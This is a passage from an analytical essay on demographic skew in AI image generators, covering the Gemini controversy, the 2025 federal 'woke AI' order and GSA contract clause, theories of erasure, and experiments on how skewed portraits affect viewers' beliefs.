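The conservative complaint had a basis, and Google conceded the main part of it. The pictures were wrong, and the company had widened the mix without telling users. Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing AI company, called it "insane racist, anti-civilisational programming". Stratechery, a business newsletter, argued more mildly that Google had been willing to alter information to avoid criticism, and that timidity was the most charitable explanation. A separate complaint, about unequal refusals, doesn't depend on any view about the right mix. A product that celebrates the achievements of one race on request but declines to do so for another treats users' requests unequally.

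Some of the campaign's claims went well beyond the evidence. Robertson notes that some accounts alleged a conspiracy to avoid depicting White people, and that at least one used a coded antisemitic reference to assign blame.

Defenders of the correction could point to a 2023 Washington Post investigation, which found that the prompt "a productive person" produced only White people, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like only people of colour. Brookings describes the companies' diversity measures as a response to such findings. Defenders could argue that Google had the right aim but carried it out badly. One of the people who posted the images of German soldiers said much the same, calling it good to portray diversity "in certain cases".

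The historical pictures also drew criticism from the other direction. A picture of an 1800s Senate full of women of colour hides the fact that the real Senate excluded them, and Robertson writes that such pictures erase a history of discrimination. People who disagreed about nearly everything else could therefore agree that the pictures of senators were wrong, but they did not agree on how to depict "an American woman". TechRound quotes the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni as saying there was "no easy fix" because there is "no single answer to what the outputs should be".

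### The 2025 executive order and its status

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, and attributes this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the faults to avoid.

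The binding part is narrower than the examples. It applies only to large language models, defined as models that answer in natural language, and only when federal agencies buy them. The models must be truthful when asked for facts, and their developers must not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this second requirement by disclosing the system prompt. A hidden instruction to diversify the people shown would therefore be more likely to violate the requirement than a published one, and a target that the user states would probably be allowed.

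The order let the White House budget office decide how far to go beyond language models. The office's memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies buying image generators to use its guidance "where practicable" when they decide what documents to ask for. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Neither the order nor the memo states what mix a generator should draw for "a person". The distinction between image generators and language models is also becoming less clear, since OpenAI's 2025 image generator is part of GPT-4o, a language model.

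The order was still in force in late 2026, but some agencies were applying it more eagerly than others. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May. Over the summer, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the "unbiased AI principles" were among the points in dispute.

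The final clause mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, though the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend the model at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October and applies to products in which a language model is a material feature. Formal rulemaking is still to follow.

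In a memo of 20 October, by contrast, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract language for it, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### Could a government require a particular mix?

The order restricts what the government buys. The Virginia team considers the opposite case, an American public body requiring generators to meet racial targets, and argues that such a rule would face two constitutional obstacles. The first is equal protection. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court treated racial balancing, meaning adjusting numbers to mirror a population, as "patently unconstitutional". The second is free speech, because forcing a company to draw a specified mix could compel it to express a message it would not choose. The rule would survive only if it were narrowly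 tailored to a compelling government interest.

The team considers measurement safer. Investigators have long classified people by race to detect discrimination in housing and employment, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Courts have also been more favorable to rules that make companies disclose how their systems work than to rules that make them judge whether their content is harmful. The team contrasts a 2024 ruling against California's required risk assessments with a 2025 case in Texas, where the court left in place a duty to describe algorithms.

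The equal protection argument is the weaker of the two. The Harvard case concerned applicants who could lose a university place because of their race, and the team itself explains the rule as one about distributing benefits and burdens among people. A lawyer in a generated picture isn't a real person who could lose a place. The free speech argument doesn't have this weakness, but it applies equally to a law that forbade companies to diversify their pictures. The 2025 order avoids the most direct form of the free speech problem because it covers only procurement, so a company can refuse the contract and keep its product as it is.

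Measuring skew may also be hard to separate from requiring a particular mix. If a school district audits three generators and rejects any whose output is more than ten points from the census, vendors who want the contract effectively have a racial target. The Virginia team avoids this by publishing the distances without a pass mark and letting the district decide how to use them. Neither constitutional limit applies when Google and OpenAI choose a mix for themselves, because both limits bind governments.

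## Erasure: the argument that absence from the images is a harm

An audit can show that a generator seldom draws Southeast Asian people when asked for "a person". Researchers who call this absence erasure also claim that it harms people, which an audit can't establish. The most direct evidence of harm comes from people who looked for themselves in generated pictures.

### What people said when they looked for themselves

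In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users of 12 nationalities. Each looked at two sets of 50 pictures that version 2.1 had made from prompts matching their own nationality or gender, such as "a front-facing photo of a man from Canada". Participants ranked the pictures by how well they fitted their expectations, and the interviewers asked whether they saw themselves in the pictures.

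A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either set. "Canada is no longer a country of tall white guys with beards," he said. A Bangladeshi woman from an Indigenous community found no one like her among 50 pictures of Bangladeshi women. "We're small but we're there," she said. An Indian man from a city saw mostly rural people. He thought this made sense because he isn't part of the country's majority, but he had expected one or two of the 50 to resemble him. By his standard, a small group should appear at least sometimes, even if not in proportion to its size.

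The Bangladeshi woman's result could have been bad luck, since a fair set of 50 would leave out a group that makes up 1% of a population about 60% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the Canadian's result, because well over a tenth of Canadians have Asian origins, and a fair set of 50 would leave out a group of even 10% only about once in 200 tries.

The interview prompts all named a country or a gender. For the plain prompt "a front-facing photo of a person", 133 people recruited online each chose 20 of 50 pictures and ranked them from most to least like what they had expected. The two pictures most often placed near the top were only 38th and 40th in similarity to the rest of the set. The picture third most similar to the rest came last in 39 of the 133 rankings. The model's typical person therefore often differed from what participants had expected, though race may not be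 the reason, since an odd-looking face would also rank low.

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues worked with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well, most of them academics or museum and arts workers. Participants suggested prompts and discussed the pictures four models made from them. Some pictures showed White people even for the prompts "Children eating street food in Varanasi" and "People eating street food in Lahore". Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought a "South Asian family" looked Indian, and a prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day produced Hindi text. One Pakistani participant feared that without better pictures "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are".

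Each participant saw four pictures per prompt, which Qadri and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate how often a model makes such mistakes. The models in both studies are also several generations old. The accounts are good evidence that some people notice their group's absence and mind it, but weaker evidence that this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers showed people sets of pictures and asked them to look.

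### Symbolic annihilation

The idea that absence can do harm is older than image generators. The communications researcher George Gerbner argued in a 1972 chapter on television violence that appearing in fiction signifies social existence, and that "absence means symbolic annihilation". He wrote the chapter for a research programme of the US Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior.

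The sociologist Gaye Tuchman applied the phrase "symbolic annihilation" to American women in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978), using it for media that condemned women, trivialised them or left them out. Studies from 1954 to 1975 had found about two men on television for every woman, although women were 51% of the population. Gerbner made a similar point about race in the Media Education Foundation's *The Killing Screens Transcript*, where he describes the cast of prime-time drama as badly distorted, with too many White men.

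Tuchman's evidence, like that of the audits, consisted largely of counts. To link these counts to harm, she relied on psychological research in which children copied what they saw without being rewarded for it. If television mostly showed women as housewives, she reasoned, girls might hope only to be housewives. She presented this as a supposition and called it plausible. Rosalind Gill, in *Gender*, later remarked on the "extraordinary confidence" of media analysis in that period.

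Qadri and colleagues adapt the phrase to generated pictures as "algorithmic symbolic annihilation". They mean that algorithms repeat and amplify an outsider's story about a culture, which affects how its members see themselves and how others see them. Like Tuchman's version, the term covers bad depictions as well as missing ones.

### What counts as erasure

In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that computer vision systems rarely decide who gets a job or a loan, citing Kate Crawford's 2017 keynote *The Trouble with Bias* among other sources. But the output of these systems can change what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. The researchers divide these harms into four types, using examples from software that labels photographs.

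| Harm | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treating a social group as natural and fixed | Sorting everyone into two genders by appearance |
| Stereotyping | Spreading an over-generalised belief about a group | Tagging female doctors "nurse" |
| Demeaning | Suggesting that a group deserves less respect | Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" |
| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group, or things bound up with its identity | Not tagging people in hijabs "person" |

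Tagging software turns pictures into words, while a generator does the reverse. The counterpart of the last example is therefore a generator that never draws anyone in a hijab when the prompt is "a person".

Katzman and colleagues tie all four harms to social hierarchies that cast some groups as inferior, so under their definition the same shortfall can count as erasure for one group but not for another. In 2024, Gemini appeared to draw too few White people when asked for "an American woman". If it did so systematically, that was erasure under Shelby and colleagues' definition, which requires only systematic absence or under-representation. Under Katzman and colleagues' definition, it was erasure only if the pictures also helped to confine White people to a subordinate position. Critics can call this a double standard, and defenders can answer that the harm lies in the social ranking, so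 a shortfall matters only when it supports that ranking.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object that writers use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for the result. They use "erasure" only for what a system does, and define it as presenting a social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is. Their examples include denying that a group exists, treating two groups as the same and playing down a past persecution.

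On this definition, a picture can show people and still erase them. Gemini's pictures of 1800s senators fit the definition because they hid a history of exclusion. Katzman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which software tags a picture of women suffragists marching as "people", "walking" and "street".

Corvi and colleagues designed their framework for single pieces of text, and they acknowledge that it would need some adaptation for distributions. That gap matters here because only a whole set of portraits can leave a group out, and a single portrait of a White woman doesn't deny that anyone exists.

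### The argument in steps

Put together, the case that a skewed default harms the missing groups runs as follows.

1. When a prompt leaves race open, the generator draws one group far more often than its share and draws some others seldom or never.
2. Many people see such pictures repeatedly, often without having chosen the mix.
3. People form their idea of an ordinary person partly from the examples they keep seeing.
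4. The pictures therefore make the over-represented group seem more like the standard case of a person, and the missing groups less so.
5. A group that seems less like the standard case loses standing, or its members come to think less of themselves or their options.

The audits support the first premise strongly for some products, such as the two that drew about 96% White people, and weakly for others. The second premise is harder to assess because OpenAI's figure of 4 billion pictures a week covers pictures of every kind and doesn't separate out those showing a person whose race the user didn't specify.

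Research on television tested something close to the third premise. *Television Violence, Victimization, and Power* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes a project that recorded how television portrayed the world, then questioned adults and children to find out what they had absorbed from it. But television took up far more of people's days than generated portraits do now. Tuchman reports that the average American household had a set on for more than six hours a day in winter.

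Experiments can test the fourth premise directly. The fifth needs a different kind of support, because it goes from a belief about what is common to a judgement about who matters. A viewer could come to expect White faces in portraits without valuing anyone else less. Tuchman, following Gerbner, answered that viewers read presence on the screen as approval. Her example was the suburban family of 1950s television, which was the American ideal but not the most common kind of family. Her answer works for generated portraits if viewers take the default as an ideal or as a computer's summary of humanity, but much less well if they take it as a quirk of the software.

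The argument also applies to more groups than its supporters usually discuss. The eight open models that Wei and colleagues tested almost never generated images of anyone who looked over 60. If its premises hold, old people have at least as strong a complaint as any racial group.

### Wrong in itself, or wrong through its effects?

Suppose a generator makes a million portraits, nearly all of White people, and nobody ever looks at them. Someone who thinks erasure is wrong only because of what it does to people will see no harm, but someone who thinks it is wrong in itself may still object.

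*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) defines representational harm as a change in how people think or feel about a group, including their own, that can leave someone worse off. Hostile behaviour is evidence of such a change but isn't the harm itself. Chien and Danks criticise earlier definitions for leaving it unclear whether biased outputs cause inequality or merely reflect it. In their main example, a chatbot asked for famous soccer stars names only men. They ask whether a player who isn't a man becomes less likely to pursue the sport, feels more stress or sees soccer as more of a male domain. By this standard, a default that is 96% White creates a risk of harm, but researchers still have to find out whether the harm occurs.

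The Canadian man's sadness and the Bangladeshi woman's disappointment count as effects of this kind, but they don't establish that viewers in general change their idea of an ordinary person.

Corvi and colleagues come closer to the view that an image can be objectionable for what it expresses. They hold that an output entrenches a harmful hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, whatever anyone later believes, though they classify this entrenchment as an effect on the world. Balestri calls a generator's picture of an unspecified human "a normative statement about what constitutes a 'default' person", which would make the picture objectionable for what it expresses.

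The view that absence is wrong in itself is most plausible as a complaint about developers. If a school left its Black pupils out of the yearbook, most people would call that wrong even if it changed nobody's opinion of anyone. Those pupils were entitled to a place, and an editor left them out. Image generation differs in both respects, because nobody in particular is entitled to appear when a user types "a person", and the software draws at random. But a company that knows its default is 96% White and releases the product anyway is closer to the editor's position.

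If good experiments found that skewed portraits leave viewers unchanged, Chien and Danks's approach would imply that there was little harm beyond the distress of people who noticed the skew. The view that absence is wrong in itself does not depend on effects on viewers, so experiments can neither refute nor support it.

Judging images by their effects also means counting any harm done by correcting them. Chien and Danks consider a system that depicts computer scientists only as White or Asian men. Showing more women might make some men less likely to picture themselves in the job. They argue that men were never entitled to that advantage, because it came from a biased history, so removing it can be justified even though it may count as a harm.

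### Objections and replies

One objection is that users can ask for whatever race they want. This is mostly true of recent models, which nearly always drew the race that Sambandham and Schön named in their prompts. The White people in Lahore and Varanasi are a partial counterexample, but those prompts named a place and the models are old. A better reply is that most people who see a picture, such as a generated portrait in an advertisement, didn't write the prompt and can't change it. Some users also have to specify race when others don't. The Canadian man would have had to write "Asian" to see someone like himself, while a White Canadian could leave race out.

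Supporters of the argument can accept that a single image erases no one. Katzman and colleagues say that representational harm concerns the standing of a group, not particular individuals, and Chien and Danks add that effects too small to matter for one person can matter across a population. If a picture makes each viewer very slightly less likely to apply for a job, the total effect could be large. But this reasoning assumes that each picture has some effect and that the effects accumulate, which they may not do if each fades before the next exposure.

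One objection is that the skew only mirrors existing media. Tuchman didn't regard mirroring as a defence. Her "reflection hypothesis" was that television reflects a society's dominant values, which can lag behind how people live, and she worried that it was preparing girls for a world that no longer existed. A generator trained on old photographs could do the same. Generators may also reflect their sources inaccurately, since the White majority was far smaller in the LAION-400M training pictures than in the two commercial generators' portraits. The objection still has some force against a claim about effects, because if people already see the same skew in films and advertisements, generated portraits may add little to its effect. The relevant measure is how much they add.

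*More depictions may mean more stereotypes.* The interviews support this objection. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a woman from Venezuela, it blocked 8 of the 50 pictures as too sexual to display, and the Venezuelan participant was at first "too mad to talk". Qadri and colleagues found that pictures of Dalits, who are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, showed dirt and hardship but none of their celebrations or arts. Tuchman notes the same problem in television soap operas, where women made up about half the characters but most of the characters shown at work were men.

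Chien and Danks conclude that swapping one group for another doesn't cancel a stereotype. Making the criminal in a story a woman, for example, doesn't stop readers from associating crime with men. They recommend stories that members of a group tell about their own experience. The objection therefore counts against raising a group's share without checking how the group appears. A company that left a group out to avoid stereotyping it would still cause harm, because Katzman and colleagues count erasure as a harm alongside stereotyping.

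Counting people by race may itself do harm. Katzman and colleagues argue that the obvious way to avoid reifying groups (treating them as natural and fixed) is to remove group labels, which conflicts with the obvious way to avoid erasing groups, applying the labels correctly. They think the choice should depend on the use, so software that describes pictures to blind people may need labels that a social media platform would do better to drop. An audit of generated portraits avoids one of their worries, because it doesn't impose a label on a real person who might reject it. But it can still reify groups, and a fixed list of categories can leave people out. For example, of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 32 studied gender bias, but only six looked beyond men and women.

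### What an average share can hide

Absence, stereotyping and homogenisation are different faults. A group can be missing, appear mainly in stereotypical roles, or have members who all look alike. The group's average share can look fine in each case. In this invented example, three generators each respond equally often to three prompts, and the figures give the share of people from one group.

| Prompt | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
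|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| a doctor | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| a street cleaner | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Faces within the group | varied | varied | nearly identical |

Generator B leaves the group out of the images for two prompts and concentrates it in a low-paid job, so absence and stereotyping occur together. Generator C gives the group its full share for every prompt but draws nearly the same face each time. Reporting each prompt separately would reveal B's problem, but a measure of how alike the faces are, such as the Virginia team's, is needed to detect the repetition in C.

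The Venezuelan participant said that the women in her pictures all had the same nose, and Ghosh and colleagues took similarity scores of 0.62 to 0.79 as confirmation. But those scores need a comparison, and the pictures for the plain prompt "person" scored higher, from 0.67 to 0.83. By this measure, the pictures of Venezuelan women were slightly more varied than the default ones. She may still have been right about the noses, because the score compares whole pictures.

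Homogenising a large group can also erase a smaller one inside it. The Bangladeshi woman's 50 pictures were generated from a prompt for women from Bangladesh, and she found them fairly accurate except that her own community was missing. An audit with a single "Asian" category could have counted all 50 as Asian women, and the results would not have shown that her community was missing.

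## Experiments on people who were shown skewed images

One argument against a skewed default is that seeing one group repeatedly makes it seem more like the standard case. Psychologists can test this by comparing people who see skewed pictures with people who see balanced ones, or with people who see none. The comparison with balanced pictures shows what effect a company could have by correcting its generator, but only the comparison with no pictures shows whether skewed pictures make people's beliefs more skewed than they already were.

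Most of these experiments use pictures of people in particular jobs, so they test participants' ideas about who does which work more than their ideas about what an ordinary person looks like.

### Guessing how many people in a job are White

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered survey experiments on Americans. In the one on race, participants saw six generated portraits of chefs, dietitians or journalists. Some saw six White faces, and others saw one face from each of six racial groups. Both sets had three men and three women. Participants noted the age, gender and race of each person, then guessed what percentage of Americans in that job are White. Another 135 people answered the question without seeing any pictures.

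The other three experiments had the same structure but asked about beards, head coverings and men in three jobs. The table shows how guesses differed from those of people who saw no pictures.

| Percentage that participants guessed | After the skewed set | After the varied set |
|---|---|---|
| People in a job who are White | no significant difference | lower |
| People in a job who are men | higher | lower |
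| Middle Eastern men who have beards | higher | lower |
| Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | higher | lower |

AlDahoul and colleagues write in their abstract that non-inclusive faces increase racial and gender biases. Their evidence on racial bias comes from the questions about beards and head coverings, which concern how alike the members of a group seem. The faces did not increase bias on the question closest to racial skew, in the first row. The researchers chart the size of the differences, but their text discusses only direction and significance.

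In these experiments, a lower guess of the White share also counted as less biased, even if it was less accurate. Most American dietitians and journalists are White, but the varied set of images was only one-sixth White, so it could have pulled some people's guesses below the true figure. Participants had also just recorded the race of six people, so some may have realized what the question was about.

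The all-White set was more extreme than the model's usual output. The pictures came from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion that depicted 61% of chefs, 80% of journalists and 88% of dietitians as White. At those rates, a random set of six portraits would be all White about 5%, 26% and 45% of the time, respectively. For "a photo of a person", 47% of SDXL's 10,000 pictures showed a White person and 33% a Black person, so a set of six would be all White about 1% of the time. With the two commercial generators that Balestri tested, this would happen about 80% of the time.

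### Choosing a likely financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a longer exposure and found that skewed pictures did change people's answers. They randomly divided 100 people into two groups of 50. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager.

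One group then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, shown three at a time for 1.5 seconds, 100 times. White men made up 85% of the pictures and White women 11%. The other group saw fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

| Person chosen | Before generated managers | After | Before fractals | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
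| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The share of choices that went to White men rose by 5.8 points in the first group and fell by 1.1 in the second. The gap of seven points is about 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), conventionally a small to medium effect. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 1 to 13 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Glickman and Sharot replicated the effect in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

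They argue that the shift took people further from the truth, since men held only 44.3% of these jobs in the United States and not all of those men are White. But the experiment can't separate race from gender. White women gained nothing, although nearly all the pictures showed White people, and more than half of White men's gain came from Asian women. The pictures seem to have strengthened an association with White men in particular.

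The comparison with people who saw fractals is also weak. A group that saw a racially balanced set of manager images would have shown how much of the change came from the skew.

### Why the all-White set may have had no visible effect

One simple model can account for both results. Suppose that people move a fixed fraction *k* of the way from what they already believe, *b*, towards the share they see in the pictures, *s*:

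$$b' = b + k(s - b)$$

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, choices of White men went from 32% towards 85% and reached 38%, so *k* was about 0.11. (Choices aren't quite the same as beliefs about shares, so this is only a rough figure.)

If people start out thinking 70% of journalists are White, then with the same *k*, an all-White set would raise their guess by 3.3 points, and a set that is one-sixth White would lower it by 5.9. If each group had 135 people and their guesses had a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference would need to be about 4.8 points to be significant. The experiment would detect the effect of the varied set but miss that of the all-White set, which is the pattern AlDahoul and colleagues found.

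The starting belief and the spread are invented, and six portraits may well shift people's beliefs less than 300 views do. Still, the example shows why a null result for the all-White set is weak evidence that such pictures are harmless. It also suggests that skewed pictures have the least effect on people who already expect the skew.

### Stereotypical pictures that did not strengthen a stereotype

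A larger set of experiments, published in 2025, fits that suggestion, although it concerns gender. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, by Sim, Brigham and colleagues, reports three studies in which a total of 1,881 people used what looked like a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a menu and saw four pictures for each. The prompts included 12 jobs with a strong gender stereotype, and the researchers controlled how many of the four people pictured were women.

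Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. Someone who links men with brilliance will sort faster when words for men and words like "genius" share a key. A score of 0 means no link in either direction, and a positive score means a link between men and brilliance.

| Pictures of people in jobs | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
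| None, only objects and animals | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four fit it | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four go against it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The stereotypical pictures did not raise the score. This null result is fairly informative, because the confidence interval for the all-stereotypical set excludes an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations. Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief exposure can't add much to an association that was already strong. Answers to direct questions about men, women and brilliance showed no effect either.

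Pictures that went against the stereotype lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations in the first study. In the second study, the reduction was significant only in comparison with people who had used no generator, and in the third there was no reduction. A simple average of the three comparisons with the objects-only group gives a reduction of about 0.11, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Sim and colleagues ran the third study in February 2025 and wonder whether news about diversity policy after the presidential inauguration had worn participants out. That is possible, but a small or nonexistent effect would explain the three results equally well.

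### Knowing that AI made the picture

AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that an artist had made the pictures and others that AI had, and the label made no significant difference in any of the four experiments. They were testing whether people learn more from a generated portrait than from an artist's picture, since viewers might treat the generated one as a computer's neutral summary of the world.

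Glickman and Sharot did find that it mattered whether people thought they were dealing with software or a person, but in a task where the software gave an opinion. Participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a program that leaned towards "sad". By the last round, they called 61% of the groups sad before seeing the program's answer, although only half were. When the researchers passed the program off as another person, the figure was only 55%. People may defer to a computer's stated judgement but not see the pictures it generates as judgements.

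Labeling pictures as AI-generated can also affect how people judge them. In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) first audited portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and found that almost all showed White men, who tended to be older. They then showed pictures to 495 people. Participants who believed the pictures were AI-generated saw less bias in them, but only when the pictures showed college students. When the pictures showed older people, participants reported more moral outrage if they believed AI had generated them.

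*Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, from the German research institute bidt, reports preliminary findings that people see AI systems as fairer than human creators but think AI content deserves closer scrutiny. This is relevant to whether viewers would notice a skew and discount it. However, the experiment compared age groups, not races, and measured what people thought of the pictures, so it doesn't show whether skewed portraits change beliefs about anyone.

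### Faces that look alike, and what viewers conclude

The experiments on beards and head coverings followed from a measurement of homogenisation. AlDahoul and colleagues had SDXL make 1,000 pictures of people from each of six racial groups and, like the Virginia team, used face embeddings to measure how similar the members of each group looked.

Portraits of White people were the least alike and those of Middle Eastern people the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61. In a sample the researchers examined by eye, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin, and all the women seemed to wear traditional clothes. The Virginia audit instead found the strongest homogenisation among Black people, but it used other models and didn't name a race in its prompts.

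The researchers then retrained SDXL on varied photographs from Flickr. The similarity fell from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino people and to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people. The varied sets of pictures in the two experiments came from this version.

Those experiments are the clearest cases in which skewed pictures pushed Americans' beliefs about an ethnic group beyond where they already stood. The pictures did show that group, though, so the experiments support the complaint about homogenisation but not the one about absence.

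AlDahoul and colleagues also made a version of SDXL that draws the six racial groups in nearly equal numbers for "a photo of a person". It picks at random from 12 retrained variants, each specialised in one combination of race and gender. In its pictures of accountants, their classifier labelled 6% of people Latino and 28% Middle Eastern, although the target for each was about 17%. Some of that difference may come from the classifier, which was particularly poor at recognising Latino people in SDXL's pictures.

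### Behaviour, duration and the people left out

The experiments on generated images come closest to measuring behaviour, rather than guesses on a survey, when they have people choose a picture. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) audited 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva, then ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. People were more likely to pick a stereotypical picture when more of the available pictures were stereotypical in race or sex.

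Someone who chooses at random from a set that is 80% stereotypical will pick a stereotypical picture 80% of the time, which explains part of this result. Gao and colleagues found that people's existing biases also contributed. Telling people about the stereotypes led some to avoid the ones they considered harmful, but not the ones they considered harmless. People could easily see a mostly White set of portraits as harmless, in which case a warning might do little. The person who then picks a picture for a website or a slide passes the skew on to everyone who sees it.

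Some evidence on hiring comes from image search, which is older than image generators. Sim and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who saw more stereotypical search results for a job favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotypical ones. This compares two sets of pictures, so it doesn't show that the stereotypical results made anyone's decisions worse than they had been before.

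There is even less evidence about how long the effects last. Glickman and Sharot tested people right after they saw the pictures and leave open whether the change lasts. Sim and colleagues invited some participants to retake the association test about ten weeks later. But the stereotypical pictures had not strengthened the association, so the later test could show only whether the reduction from the counter-stereotypical pictures had lasted. They also found that more frequent users of image generators hold more sexist views, but this could just as well reflect who uses the products as any effect of using them.

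None of these experiments was designed to measure harm to members of the missing group. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that narrow depictions could damage self-esteem and a sense of belonging, but their surveys didn't ask about either. The closest result is in Sim and colleagues' second study, where pictures that went against the stereotype lowered the association score among women but not among men. However, the difference between women and men was not statistically significant, and the pictures added women to a job instead of leaving them out.

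All the experiments with reported samples tested adults. Glickman and Sharot think children might absorb a skew more readily because their ideas are less settled. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason to study children.

### An experiment that would test erasure

No experiment of this kind has isolated the effect of leaving a racial group out of pictures of unspecified people. Such an experiment would need far more than six portraits. If Black people's fair share of portraits were 12%, a fair set of six would include no Black person 46% of the time, so viewers could infer almost nothing from their absence. With 40 portraits, that chance falls below 1%.

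Researchers could start with a few hundred portraits from a neutral prompt, made by a product whose output is about 96% White and includes no Black people. They would randomly assign participants to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Default | The product's portraits, unchanged |
| Black people included | The same set, with 12% of the White people replaced by Black people |
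| Asian people added | The same set, with 12% of the White people replaced by Asian people |
| No people | Landscapes |

The replacements would match the originals in age, gender, clothing, expression and picture quality. The third condition is needed because adding Black people also makes the set less White. If only the second condition changed how viewers think of Black people, the cause would be the presence of Black people in the images, not greater variety in general.

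Participants would see ten pictures a day for four weeks and rate something unrelated to race, such as sharpness. This design would be closer to ordinary use than 300 views in one sitting and would give participants less reason to guess the study's purpose.

The researchers would measure each person's views before the first picture, the day after the last picture, and again three months later. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) also measured views first in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, where participants chose character traits for strangers' faces before getting suggestions from a simulated AI.

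Experiments need to measure separately at least how common people think a group is and whom they treat as the standard case. Participants could show the first by guessing how many Americans are Black. To test the second, researchers could ask them to choose one face from a balanced set to illustrate a real leaflet on human health, which would also measure behaviour. If the skewed images changed the guesses but not the choice of face, they would have misinformed people without making the missing group seem less ordinary to them.

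The study should recruit enough Black participants to analyse their answers separately, and should ask them about belonging, self-esteem and whether the product seems made for people like them. The interviews by Ghosh and colleagues suggest that some people would notice and mind, but the interviews had no comparison group.

If the true effect were 0.46 standard deviations, a study with about 75 people per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Mildly skewed pictures seen over a month might well have a smaller effect, and detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take roughly 1,600 people per condition, before allowing for dropouts. A study that large could also give a useful null result, by showing that any effect is too small to matter.

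The landscape condition is needed to interpret a difference between the first two conditions. If people who saw the default images were less likely to choose a Black face than people who saw landscapes, the product would have made people's existing ideas worse. If those two groups chose alike and only the people who saw Black faces differed, the default would not have changed existing ideas, and correcting it would improve on the status quo rather than remove a harm.

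A version for children could use shorter sessions and ask them to draw or pick "a person" afterwards. The children would take part with their parents' consent, and those in the default condition would see images no more skewed than the ones the product already gives its users.
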